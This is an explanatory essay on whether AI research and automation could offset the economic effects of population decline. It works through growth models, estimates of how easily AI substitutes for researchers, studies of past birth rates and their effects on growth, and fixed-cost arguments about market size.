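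In projections by Benzell and colleagues, transformative AI greatly changes how world output is divided among countries. Using the UN's 2024 population figures, they project that the United States will produce 14.4% of world output in 2100 if recent trends continue, and 25.3% with transformative AI. China's share differs less between the two scenarios, at 14.9% and 16.9%. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa was 5.9% of the American level in 2017 and falls to 4.6% by 2100 on recent trends. With transformative AI it falls to 1.6%, because investors send their capital to the places that use the new technology. Benzell and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Benzell and Ye in which transformative AI raises US output in 2050 by 71% but leaves world output almost unchanged.

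The return on capital changes even more. In an ageing world, many people have savings and relatively few work, so the real return falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100. With transformative AI, the return in 2100 is 6.1% because the new technology requires much more capital. Using the UN's 2024 population figures instead of its 2017 figures changes that return by at most half a percentage point, with or without transformative AI.

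Population still matters. Switching to the later UN figures lowers projected world output in 2100 by 10% on recent trends, and using the UN's low-fertility projection would lower it by a third. In sub-Saharan Africa, AI at the frontier does little to make up for the missing workers, because producers there do not adopt the technology. The change of projection reduces the region's output in 2100 by 20% on recent trends and by 19.8% with transformative AI.

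The important term in the argument about ideas is A, which in Jones's model is the stock of ideas and grows faster when more people are looking for them. Benzell and his co-authors instead set each region's path for productivity growth in advance, so growth does not slow when there are fewer people or speed up when AI becomes more capable. Output per worker therefore grows by 2.1% a year whichever UN projection they use, and the loss from a smaller population comes almost entirely from having fewer workers.

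Their transformative AI is also milder than AI that can do most research and other work, since American workers in the model still earn 40% of national income in 2050. The results are useful for studying pensions, capital and the balance between countries. They can't show whether AI would make up for lost inventors, because the model doesn't include invention by people or AI.

### A verdict on each work

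The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's 2026 volume *Demographic Headwinds* is about the economic consequences of lower birth rates and longer lives. In one chapter, *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kevin Kuruc (2026), who has worked with Geruso and Spears, argues that depopulation would help the environment far less than people commonly believe, and that complacency about it may do harm. AI that does research could change how quickly societies clean up pollution, but Kuruc's main claim does not depend on people remaining the source of ideas. The verdict below covers only his chapter.

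| Work | How AI enters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UN projections | Only through births, deaths and migration | Leave AI out, but predict nothing about innovation |
| Extensions past 2100 | Not at all | Sound as illustrations, weak as forecasts |
| Jones, 2022 | Absent from the equations, named in the conclusion | A conditional result, stated as one |
| Jones, 2023 | A possible tailwind for growth | Does not assume AI away |
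| Geruso and Spears, 2023 draft | Catastrophe, childcare and successor to humanity | Assumes away AI as a researcher, though with hedged conclusions |
| Published chapter | Absent from Geruso's overview | Open; the overview gives no answer to the objection |
| *After the Spike* | Absent from the projection | Conditional on birth rates; the claim about progress needs the defence Spears gives in interviews |
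| Spears on Hear This Idea and with Pethokoukis | Possible substitute or complement | Argues that the conclusion survives AI |
| *Terra Incognita* | A caveat in the closing remarks | Conditional, and mostly about the near future |
| Benzell and colleagues | A rising capital share, at three speeds | Includes AI as automation, leaves it out of invention |
| Kuruc | No necessary part in the main claim | The objection largely misses it |

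## Whether AI can replace people as the source of ideas

Benzell and his co-authors model AI as a worker but not as an inventor. The critics' argument is about invention, so testing it means putting AI into the equation for new ideas. Their argument has four steps:

1. Progress depends on research effort, whoever or whatever supplies it.
2. AI can supply research effort.
3. The amount of AI can keep growing while the population shrinks.
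4. So research effort can keep growing too, and innovation no longer depends on the number of people.

The growth theory behind the depopulation warning supports the claim that only effort matters, since a new alloy is just as useful whether a person or a program found it. The claim that AI can keep growing also looks safe for the next few decades. AI is growing far faster than any human population ever has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year.

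Most of the disagreement is about whether AI can supply research effort, because that could mean doing all of a researcher's work or only part of it. The critics' conclusion follows easily if AI does all of the work. If people still do part of it, the conclusion depends on how their work combines with AI's.

### AI in the ideas equation

To put AI into Charles Jones's equation, replace the number of people, N, with research effort, R:

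growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, λ = 1 and β = 3, so ideas eventually grow a third as fast as effort. The cases below differ only in how N people and an amount C of AI combine to produce R.

If AI is a full substitute for researchers, then R = N + C, where C is the number of researchers the AI could replace. If C grows by 10% a year, it eventually becomes much larger than N, so effort also grows by 10% a year and ideas by 10%/3, or about 3.3%. Population size doesn't affect this rate and barely affects the path towards it. If AI starts with only 1% of the research capacity of people and the population shrinks by 1% a year, AI overtakes people after about 42 years. After a century, the stock of ideas is 4.10 times today's, compared with 4.12 times if the population stays constant. Depopulation therefore makes people half a percent poorer after a century, compared with 10% poorer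 if there is no AI.

Now suppose AI is a partial substitute, with

R = N^(1−s) × C^s

where s is AI's share in research. An extra 1% of AI raises effort by s percent, and an extra 1% of people raises it by 1 − s percent. If s is 0.5, AI input grows by 10% and the population shrinks by 1%, effort grows by 5 − 0.5 = 4.5% a year and ideas by 1.5%. With a constant population, ideas would grow by about 1.7%. AI's share doesn't have to be large to prevent stagnation. At these growth rates, effort keeps rising as long as s is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

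This formula gives absurd answers over very long periods. After a thousand years of 1% annual decline, fewer than half a million people would be left, but the formula would still imply that ideas grow by 1.5% a year. It is more believable for the first century or two.

Finally, suppose AI is a strict complement, so that each AI system needs a person to direct it. Once there are more systems than people can direct, further systems add nothing. Effort is then proportional to N, and the stock of ideas again has a ceiling. AI can still raise that ceiling once. If it immediately made every researcher ten times as productive, a population shrinking by 1% a year would end up with 3.14 times today's ideas, compared with 1.59 times without AI. Progress would then stop, even if people kept building more chips.

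Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the total. The formula with shares s and 1 − s has σ = 1, and strict complements have σ = 0.

| How AI enters research | Constant population | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
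| Full substitute, AI grows 10% a year | 3.3% growth | 3.3% growth |
| Full substitute, AI input constant | Slows towards zero, no ceiling | Slows towards zero, no ceiling |
| Partial (s = 0.5), AI grows 10% a year | 1.7% growth | 1.5% growth |
| Partial (s = 0.5), AI input constant | Slows towards zero, no ceiling | Ceiling at 1.91 times today's ideas |
| Strict complement | Slows towards zero, no ceiling | Ceiling at 1.59 times today's ideas |

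The rows with constant AI input matter because AI input can't grow by 10% a year forever. Three centuries at that rate would multiply the amount of AI more than a trillionfold, and chips need energy and materials. If AI is a full substitute for people, this limit doesn't seriously weaken the critics' argument, since a fixed stock of machines that people maintain and replace never shrinks. If AI is only a partial substitute, the ceiling returns once the number of machines stops growing, though only after a long period of fast progress.

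### Whether losing people costs more

Spears replies that if AI makes people more productive, "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people," as he told Pethokoukis. On Hear This Idea, his examples of technologies that make people more productive included the factory, the waterwheel, the pencil and the spreadsheet.

The partial case is a fair test of this because people and AI make each other more productive in that formula. Suppose today's research effort is 1, s is 0.9, and AI input grows 100-fold. Effort rises to about 63. A 10% fall in population then removes 0.66 units of research, compared with 0.1 without AI. Each lost person takes away more than six times as much research, so Spears is right about the absolute loss. But the loss is only about 1% of all research, compared with 10% without AI.

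For living standards, the percentage matters more. When ideas are growing steadily, 1% less research effort lowers income by about a third of a percent. The 10% fall in population therefore lowers income by about 0.35% with AI and 3.5% without it. The dollar loss could still be larger with AI if AI had made everyone more than ten times as rich, but people that rich would miss each dollar less.

The absolute claim is enough if Spears only wants to show that a future researcher could contribute more than a present one. It also fits his view that no level of progress is good enough. But his warning about stagnation requires total research effort to fall along with the population. This happens if people are a bottleneck that AI cannot get around, or if AI is a partial substitute that stops growing. The examples of pencils and spreadsheets do not establish that people are a bottleneck, because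 they are equally consistent with partial substitution.

His reply is stronger for a continuing decline than for a single 10% fall. The table shows how much poorer people are if the population shrinks by 1% a year than if it stays constant. Ideas initially grow by 1% a year, and AI input grows by 10% a year.

| AI's role in research | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% poorer | 27% poorer |
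| Strict complement | 10% | 27% |
| Partial, s = 0.5 | 12% | 37% |
| Partial, s = 0.9 | 3% | 9% |
| Full substitute | 0.5% | Almost nothing |

With an AI share of one half, depopulation reduces income by a larger fraction than it would without AI. This is because most of the ideas people have after a century are then recent and come from a period with fewer people, whereas without AI, research slows so much that most ideas date from the start of the decline or soon after, when the population was still large. A version of Spears's claim therefore survives as long as AI's share stays below about 0.6. It is weaker than the original warning, because at a share of one half even the shrinking population doesn't stagnate. After a century it has 3.9 times today's ideas, compared with 1.43 times without AI.

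Hiring at AI companies gives his reply some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while their models were improving quickly. One would expect this growth if AI made researchers more valuable, but also if the companies suddenly had far more money to spend.

### The tasks left for people

Charles Jones now includes AI in his own work on growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make economies grow faster, but he expects "weak links", tasks that limit everything else, to delay most of the gain. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity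 has not risen by the same factor.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) set out the detailed model behind this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They divide production into tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. The model therefore includes both substitution and complementarity, which fits the history of technology better than Spears's choice between them. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from shifting more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do.

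Even if AI automates some tasks completely, the tasks it can't do can act as weak links that limit total output. If AI became infinitely good at everything software now does, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by less than 2%. If it became infinitely good at all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ, which measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, the same automation of cognitive work would more than triple output.

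In the forward-looking part of the model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti use the same λ and β as in the cases above, and consider three long-run possibilities. If machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in income per person eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the two economists assume people get better at their own work. In between, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and then the long-run growth rate of income per person is

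Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly progress feeds back on itself. The formula applies if Φ is below 1. If Φ is above 1, growth becomes explosive even with a constant population.

If Φ in this formula is below 1, a constant population cannot sustain exponential growth, with or without AI, so progress still depends on people. That dependence ends if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, and 2.06 if the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry. In the first case, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some tasks.

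A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to be conclusive. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated yearly advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Their simulations also assume that the population grows by 1% a year forever. They have a model in which AI invents things but have not yet run it with a shrinking population.

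Something close to that exercise is possible with a formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI were unlimited, total research effort would be at most

N × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do. As h falls, the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, this limit stays where it is as long as h shrinks by (1 − σ)% a year. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, this is 0.7% a year, which means halving the human share of research about once a century. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, it is about 0.4% a year.

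That threshold is low. Tadepalli estimates progress from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on tests run by the evaluation organisation METR. He calculates that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the AI research work that only people could do before. At that pace, AI would take over more than nine-tenths of people's remaining tasks every year, which is hard to reconcile with the hiring at AI companies. But even one-hundredth of that pace would be enough to offset depopulation.

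But the critics' argument requires the human share, h, to keep falling. If people must always choose which questions are worth asking, or run some fixed part of every experiment, h stops falling and the ceiling returns. The tests also cover only software and research tasks that people can score. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could advance quickly at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but remain much weaker at other valuable work. A shrinking population would gain little from AI that remained weak in areas such as medicine.

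How far AI can replace people probably differs between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not Charles Jones) argues that AI's effect in a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possible combinations, not as a replacement for scientists. They find that AI gives strong help with design, as with the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and subtler help with generating questions. They also expect AI to help more in fields with plentiful data, such as biology, than in physics, where researchers have few anomalies to work from. If this pattern lasts, depopulation would slow some sciences but have little effect on others.

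Other writers think the economists give weak links too much weight. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to the weak-link assumption. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. This disagreement is mainly about speed, but for a population that starts to shrink in the second half of the century, it matters more whether people permanently keep a share of research.

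### How far computing replaces researchers

Direct estimates of σ in research are rare and come from AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how the amount of computing per staff member changed with researchers' pay relative to the price of computing. If relative pay rises by 1% and a lab responds by using 2% more computing per staff member, σ is 2.

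Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of σ. The first is 2.58, because labs bought far more computing per researcher as it became much cheaper relative to pay. By this estimate, computing is a good substitute for people. But AI researchers need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing, so a single experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is not statistically different from zero, which would make experiments and researchers strict complements.

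The data can't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing each lab used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

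Even a reliable estimate of σ near zero would give little support to the warning about depopulation. The experiments in this study are limited by chips, and Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once AI can do all the thinking that researchers do. If experiments are the bottleneck at that point, research moves only as fast as the supply of computing grows. That could prevent a sudden explosion in AI progress, but depopulation would cause stagnation only if people were the bottleneck.

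### Self-improving AI and explosive growth

So far, C has grown at a rate fixed in advance. AI may also improve itself, because some of the ideas it finds make AI a better researcher. With a fixed number of chips and no help from people, research effort is then proportional to the stock of ideas, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and growth accelerates. At exactly 1 growth is steady, and below 1 it slows down. The value that fits the whole economy is one third. At that value, doubling the stock of ideas would cut its growth rate to a quarter of what it was, and growth would keep slowing toward zero.

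The ratio seems to be higher for AI software. Tadepalli lists published central estimates from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. He gets his own estimate, 1.07, by dividing the recent growth in AI's efficiency by the growth in research staff. At that ratio, each doubling of all research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than is needed to sustain the next doubling. He compares efficiency gains to "population growth for AI labor", because the same chips can run more AI researchers when the software is more efficient.

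In Tadepalli's model, AI must both become more efficient and take over the tasks that only people can do quickly enough, because those tasks would otherwise come to dominate. He varied his inputs across the range of published evidence and found that both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random combinations. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI becomes more efficient, on which estimates differ tenfold.

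Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result using a different method. They estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, would have to raise productivity in AI research by about 15% for progress to accelerate on its own. Based on engineers' reports, they put the actual figure at around 9% and rising.

Both calculations hold the number of chips and people fixed, which makes them a much stricter test than the depopulation question requires. Critics of the warning need total research effort to keep growing while the population falls by about 1% a year, but they don't need AI progress to accelerate by itself. Both more chips and better software can add to research effort.

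Growth can also accelerate through the wider economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising by 30% a year or more. They suppose that AI can replace workers generally, so an economy can use its output to add workers by building more machines. More output then pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and more output. Growth can accelerate through this loop even if λ/β is well below 1. If doubling all machines and AI doubles output, any λ/β above zero is enough. With their λ/β of 0.32 for the United States, growth still explodes if doubling them raises output by a little over 60%.

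They also show that growth could be explosive without new ideas. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, an economy that invested a fifth of its output in AI workers and other capital could grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate of the brain's computation is a guess, and the calculation assumes that a program could be as efficient as a brain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and say that regulation and shortages of land and energy are among the things that could prevent it.

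Jones and Tonetti object that work of this kind shows what is possible in theory without measuring past automation. Their more specific objection concerns weak links, the human tasks that could hold the economy back. Erdil and Besiroglu's main equation has no such tasks because machines produce everything. That is reasonable if AI can replace workers generally, but the two sides disagree about whether it can.

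Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, include Erdil and Besiroglu's claim among those they test, and conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent. They start from the depopulation warning itself and ask whether AI could counter it, using three models:

- AI makes each researcher more productive. Growth can then explode only if the population grows, and it collapses if the population shrinks.
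- AI adds to the effective number of researchers. Growth can explode, collapse or stay constant, depending on how hard ideas are to find.
- AI helps researchers build on existing knowledge. Growth may or may not still depend on population, according to how strongly old ideas lead to new ones.

In simulations based on American data, AI alone may not keep speeding up the discovery of ideas, and any explosive growth it does cause is brief.

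The two papers start from almost the same estimate of λ/β, since Almeida and colleagues quote Charles Jones's one third, but they consider different kinds of AI. Almeida and colleagues exclude artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, because it existed only in science fiction. Their first model is therefore close to the strict complement, and it supports Spears. But it can't show that transformative AI would leave the population link intact, because it leaves out AI that could replace researchers.

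### More research or better research

All these models measure AI research in the same units as human research, which may overstate what AI can contribute. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is implausible, and a million copies of a mediocre AI may likewise fail to match one exceptional researcher.

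AI may also change which ideas people pursue. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model invention as the combination of existing ideas. A firm can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which usually works and yields a small improvement, or from distant fields, which usually fails but occasionally yields a radical one. Their formula for research effort has the same form as in the partial case above, with s as the share of research tasks that AI performs.

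AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, so firms at first attempt more radical inventions. But AI also helps their competitors. An inventor earns high profits only until someone produces something better, which happens sooner as AI takes over more of the work. Past a certain point, firms may prefer quick, small improvements to a risky breakthrough that a rival would soon replace. Knowledge can still grow faster because inventions arrive more often, but its growth can slow if firms shift far enough away from radical ideas.

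Some evidence suggests that research is already narrowing. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. Scientists who use AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference does not measure how much AI adds.

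Copies of the same model may also tend to produce the same ideas. If this lowered λ from 1 to 0.5, growth in the full-substitute case would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%. A shrinking population still would not bring back the ceiling, because the amount of AI research would keep growing.

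## Workers, customers and shared costs

Even if AI keeps discoveries coming, a smaller population could still face shortages of workers and customers. Machines can ease a shortage of workers, and the past seventy years offer some evidence of how well they do it. A shortage of customers is harder to fix with machines, because they don't consume the goods they make.

### How scarce workers encourage automation

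Suppose a fruit farmer can hire two pickers or rent a machine that does the work of both for $60,000 a year. If pickers earn $25,000 each, the farmer hires them. If workers become scarce and the wage rises to $35,000, the farmer rents the machine. Scarcity encourages automation, but here it also raises the farm's costs from $50,000 to $60,000, so it isn't obvious how a whole country could become richer.

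Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, offer an explanation. In their model, a firm develops labour-saving machines but keeps only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to other people in the economy. It therefore develops less technology than would be best for everyone. When young workers become scarce, better machines become more profitable, so the firm develops more of them and corrects part of this underinvestment. A 1% change in the number of young workers changes total output by

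s × (1 − a/b) percent

Here s is young workers' share of national income, a measures how strongly better technology reduces the value of an extra young worker, and b measures how quickly the returns to further improvements in technology diminish. If s is 0.4 and technology doesn't respond, having 10% fewer young workers lowers output by 4%. If technology does respond, output falls by 2% when a/b is 0.5 and rises by 2% when a/b is 1.5. For technology that makes young workers more valuable, a is negative, and output falls by more than 4% because having fewer young workers discourages investment in that technology. As with research, the result depends on whether machines substitute for workers or complement them.

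### Evidence from seventy years of birth rates

Acemoglu and colleagues use birth rates from 20 years before the period over which they measure growth, when the future workers were babies. Comparing population growth with income growth would mislead, because people move to places that are getting richer and live longer there. For example, they compare births per 100 people in 1950 with growth in output per adult aged 20 to 70 between 1970 and 2020. Their main sample has 107 countries and leaves out very small countries, tax havens and some countries in crisis. Within the United States, they compare wages in 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They hold the mix of age, sex, race and education constant, so that average wages don't rise just because a place gains graduates.

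The basic comparisons adjust for starting income and the starting numbers of younger and older adults. The fuller comparisons add education, urbanisation and region, and for the United States, the importance of manufacturing and farming. The table shows the estimated effect of a birth rate one point lower, such as two births a year per 100 people instead of three. The units are log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small. The figures after ± are 95% margins of error.

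| Outcome | Basic comparison | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Output per adult, countries, 1970–2020 | +23 ± 22 | +4 ± 24 |
| Output per adult, countries, two 25-year periods | +22 ± 10 | +11 ± 12 |
| Wages, US zones, 1960–2020 | +15 ± 8 | +7 ± 4 |
| Total output, countries, 1970–2020 | −2 ± 27 | Not reported |
| Total earnings, US zones, 1960–2020 | −3 ± 25 | Not reported |

The main estimate of 23 log points means about 26% more output per adult after 50 years, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The effect appears only once the babies reach working age and then grows, as expected if the supply of workers were the cause. Total output hardly differs, so the extra output per adult roughly offsets the smaller number of adults.

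Fifty years after the births, a birth rate one point lower means about 16% fewer adults of working age. If nothing else changed, output would be almost 10% lower. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, is about 15% higher. Countries with fewer births also export a larger share of high-tech goods and have a larger share of their patents in computing. More schooling, more women in work and a shift away from farming explain little of the productivity gain. In the US zones, for instance, extra college graduates account for about 1.5 points of a wage gain of more than 10 points. The evidence on automation is weaker, because automation patents clearly increase only in the first decade and the productivity estimates for American industries are too imprecise to confirm the effect.

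Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that the result for countries shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. Controlling for education, urbanisation and continent together cuts the main estimate from 23 to 4. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the data can't identify the effect with all these controls included. That may be true, but such a large drop also suggests that countries with low birth rates in 1950 had other advantages. Mexico's birth rate in 1950, for example, was 1.6 points higher than that of the United States. This would explain about three-quarters of the difference in the two countries' later growth under the basic estimate, but only about an eighth under the estimate with all controls.

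The US result holds up better, though Smith doubts that birth rates are the cause. Talented people may have moved to Boston and San Francisco after 1970 for the growing industries there, which would have raised wages regardless of the birth rate. Adjusting for education would miss much of this effect, since people with the same degree can differ greatly in ability.

The finding that total output did not fall is also less certain than it sounds. The 50-year comparison has a margin of error of 27 points, so it cannot rule out the loss of almost 10% that would occur if technology did not respond. In the more precise comparison over two 25-year periods, total output was 13 points higher where birth rates were lower, with a margin of error of 12 points.

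In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026), Science Media Center Germany collected three economists' opinions of the study. They disagree about how convincing the historical analysis is and are unsure whether the results apply to today's demographic changes. Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, praises the method and finds the conclusion about the past plausible, though not entirely new. The study is good evidence that falling birth rates do not automatically make people poorer, but weaker evidence that they make people richer.

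### Ageing and a smaller population

The Bundesbank's *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany* (2026) distinguishes between the fall in the number of people of working age and the rise in the share of them who are older. Acemoglu and colleagues try to separate these effects by comparing military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, so military deaths left an older workforce, while civilian deaths affected all ages. Across 31 countries, each 1% of the population lost as soldiers was associated with income per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985, and each 1% lost as civilians with income 3.6 log points lower. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from a shortage of young workers, not from a smaller population.

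This evidence is suggestive at best. The civilian estimate for the 31 countries could be due to chance, although it is clearer in the 18 countries with data on age. The comparison also adjusts only for income in 1935. Poland, for example, lost a very large share of its civilians, but the four decades of communism that followed could also have kept its incomes low.

If the distinction is right, it gives little reason to worry less about depopulation over centuries, because a population ages mainly while its fertility is falling. Suppose fertility settles at 1.66, so that the population shrinks by about 0.7% a year. Ignoring deaths before 70, there will eventually be about 119 people aged 45 to 70 for every 100 aged 20 to 45, compared with equal numbers in a population of constant size. That ratio then stays the same while the population keeps halving every century, so any gain from having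 relatively few young workers happens only once.

The equations in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* have the same implication. Designing a better machine costs the same however many businesses use it. If the numbers of young and older workers and the amount of capital all fall in proportion, the firm that designs machines has a smaller market and invests less in them, so output per person falls. Marois and Lutz argue, in IIASA's summary, that the structure of a population matters more for the economy than its size. That may well be right for the coming decades, when age structure will change quickly, but it is much less clear for a population that has been shrinking at a steady rate for two centuries.

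### Why these comparisons cannot test the worry about ideas

Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. Their method cannot show this for Jones's model, in which ideas cross borders and the relevant population is the world's.

Suppose one country grows by 2.5% a year and another by 2%, and both use ideas from everywhere. If a smaller world population slows discovery and takes half a percentage point off growth in each, they grow by 2% and 1.5%. The gap is still half a point, and a comparison of countries measures only that gap, so it misses the slowdown. The equation that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate includes a separate term for each period, which removes anything that affects all countries equally, including any change in the worldwide supply of ideas.

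American regions share even more with one another. Smith points out that a company can patent a robot in Boston and use it in Gary, Indiana. So low birth rates could raise a region's income relative to its neighbours' even while a fall in world population slowed progress for all of them. World population roughly tripled between 1950 and 2020, so the data contain no period of worldwide decline.

The data also contain few birth rates as low as those of some countries today. Smith quotes Fernandez-Villaverde's comparison of two low fertility rates, in which a rate of 1.56 leaves about 40% of a population after a century and a rate of 0.75 leaves only 3.5%. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of the research, *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), notes that China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.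 It also warns that technology and investment may respond differently in the age of AI.

AI could make that response stronger. If AI can do most work, businesses short of staff will be able to automate many jobs that machines can't do now, and a lack of workers will be a weak reason to fear depopulation. Smith sees a tension here with Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots lower wages. The two findings are compatible if automation raises total output but most of the gain goes to older, skilled workers and the owners of capital, as in the model. A shrinking country could then avoid a labour shortage while many of its people gain little from automation.

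### Other people as customers

Smith's more general objection is that people are customers as well as workers. Businesses buy robots because they expect someone to buy what the robots make. Smith cites a 2004 study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn that found faster population growth increases innovation in medicines.

Spears and Geruso make customers part of their case for stabilisation. Spears told Pethokoukis that a pie exists because enough people want a slice to make it worth paying the fixed costs of a bakery. He said people overlook this when they think that others leave less of the pie for them. A bus route also needs enough passengers to pay for the bus and driver, however much any one of them wants to travel. People do compete for things in limited supply, such as houses near a beach, so the argument applies only to goods that have high fixed costs but cost little to provide to one more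 person.

Spears also gives the example of someone with an unusual medical need, who is more likely to find treatment if many others have needed it too. Suppose a treatment for a disease that affects one person in five million costs $1 billion to develop and almost nothing to make.

| World population | Patients | Cost per patient | Cost per patient if AI cuts development to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
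| 10 billion | 2,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 billion | 200 | $5 million | $500,000 |

If everyone in the world shared the original cost, it would come to 10 cents each in the larger world and $1 each in the smaller one. The smaller world could easily afford the treatment, but it might have better uses for the money. Developing a treatment is worthwhile if

N × p × V ≥ F

where N is the number of people, p is the share who have the disease, V is the value of treating one patient and F is the fixed cost. If V is $2 million, the treatment is worth $4 billion to the larger world and only $400 million to the smaller one. The world needs at least 2.5 billion people before the treatment is worth its cost.

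This counts only the patients alive at one time, but a treatment also helps those born later. If researchers develop the treatment while the world has 10 billion people, a world of 1 billion can go on using it, as long as someone still makes it. Depopulation therefore does the most harm to people whose diseases are still untreatable when the population falls. A bakery or a bus route is different because someone has to pay its fixed costs every year.

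### What AI changes

If AI cuts the cost of development to a tenth, as in the last column of the table, the cost per patient in a world of 1 billion is the same as it would be in a world of 10 billion without AI. The treatment is then worth developing even in a world of only 250 million people. The larger world keeps an advantage, because it can use the same AI to treat diseases ten times as rare. But those diseases affect fewer people as costs fall, so the advantage matters less.

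Higher incomes have a similar effect. If people are willing to pay for treatment in proportion to their income, the size of the market depends on total income, not just on the number of people. If AI fully replaces researchers and the population shrinks by 1% a year, then after a century there are 37% as many people, each with about 4.1 times today's income, so the market is about 1.5 times today's size. Without AI, income per person is only 1.43 times today's, and the market shrinks by almost half.

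Higher incomes help less if the fixed cost consists of people's time. If everyone earns ten times as much, patients can pay ten times as much for a treatment, but the nurses and doctors who run its trial also cost ten times as much. The two changes cancel out, so whether sales can cover the trial depends again on the number of patients. AI therefore weakens the argument from fixed costs mainly by replacing the human work in those costs. The distribution of the extra income also matters, because if most of it goes to people who own machines, a disease common among the poor may still attract little money.

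AI systems that do research add to the supply of treatments but don't need treatment. Spears's point on Hear This Idea about people as a source of demand is therefore strongest for goods that people need and AI doesn't, such as insulin, school places and novels in Icelandic. AI systems do need chips and electricity, so their demand helps pay for factories and power stations that people also use.

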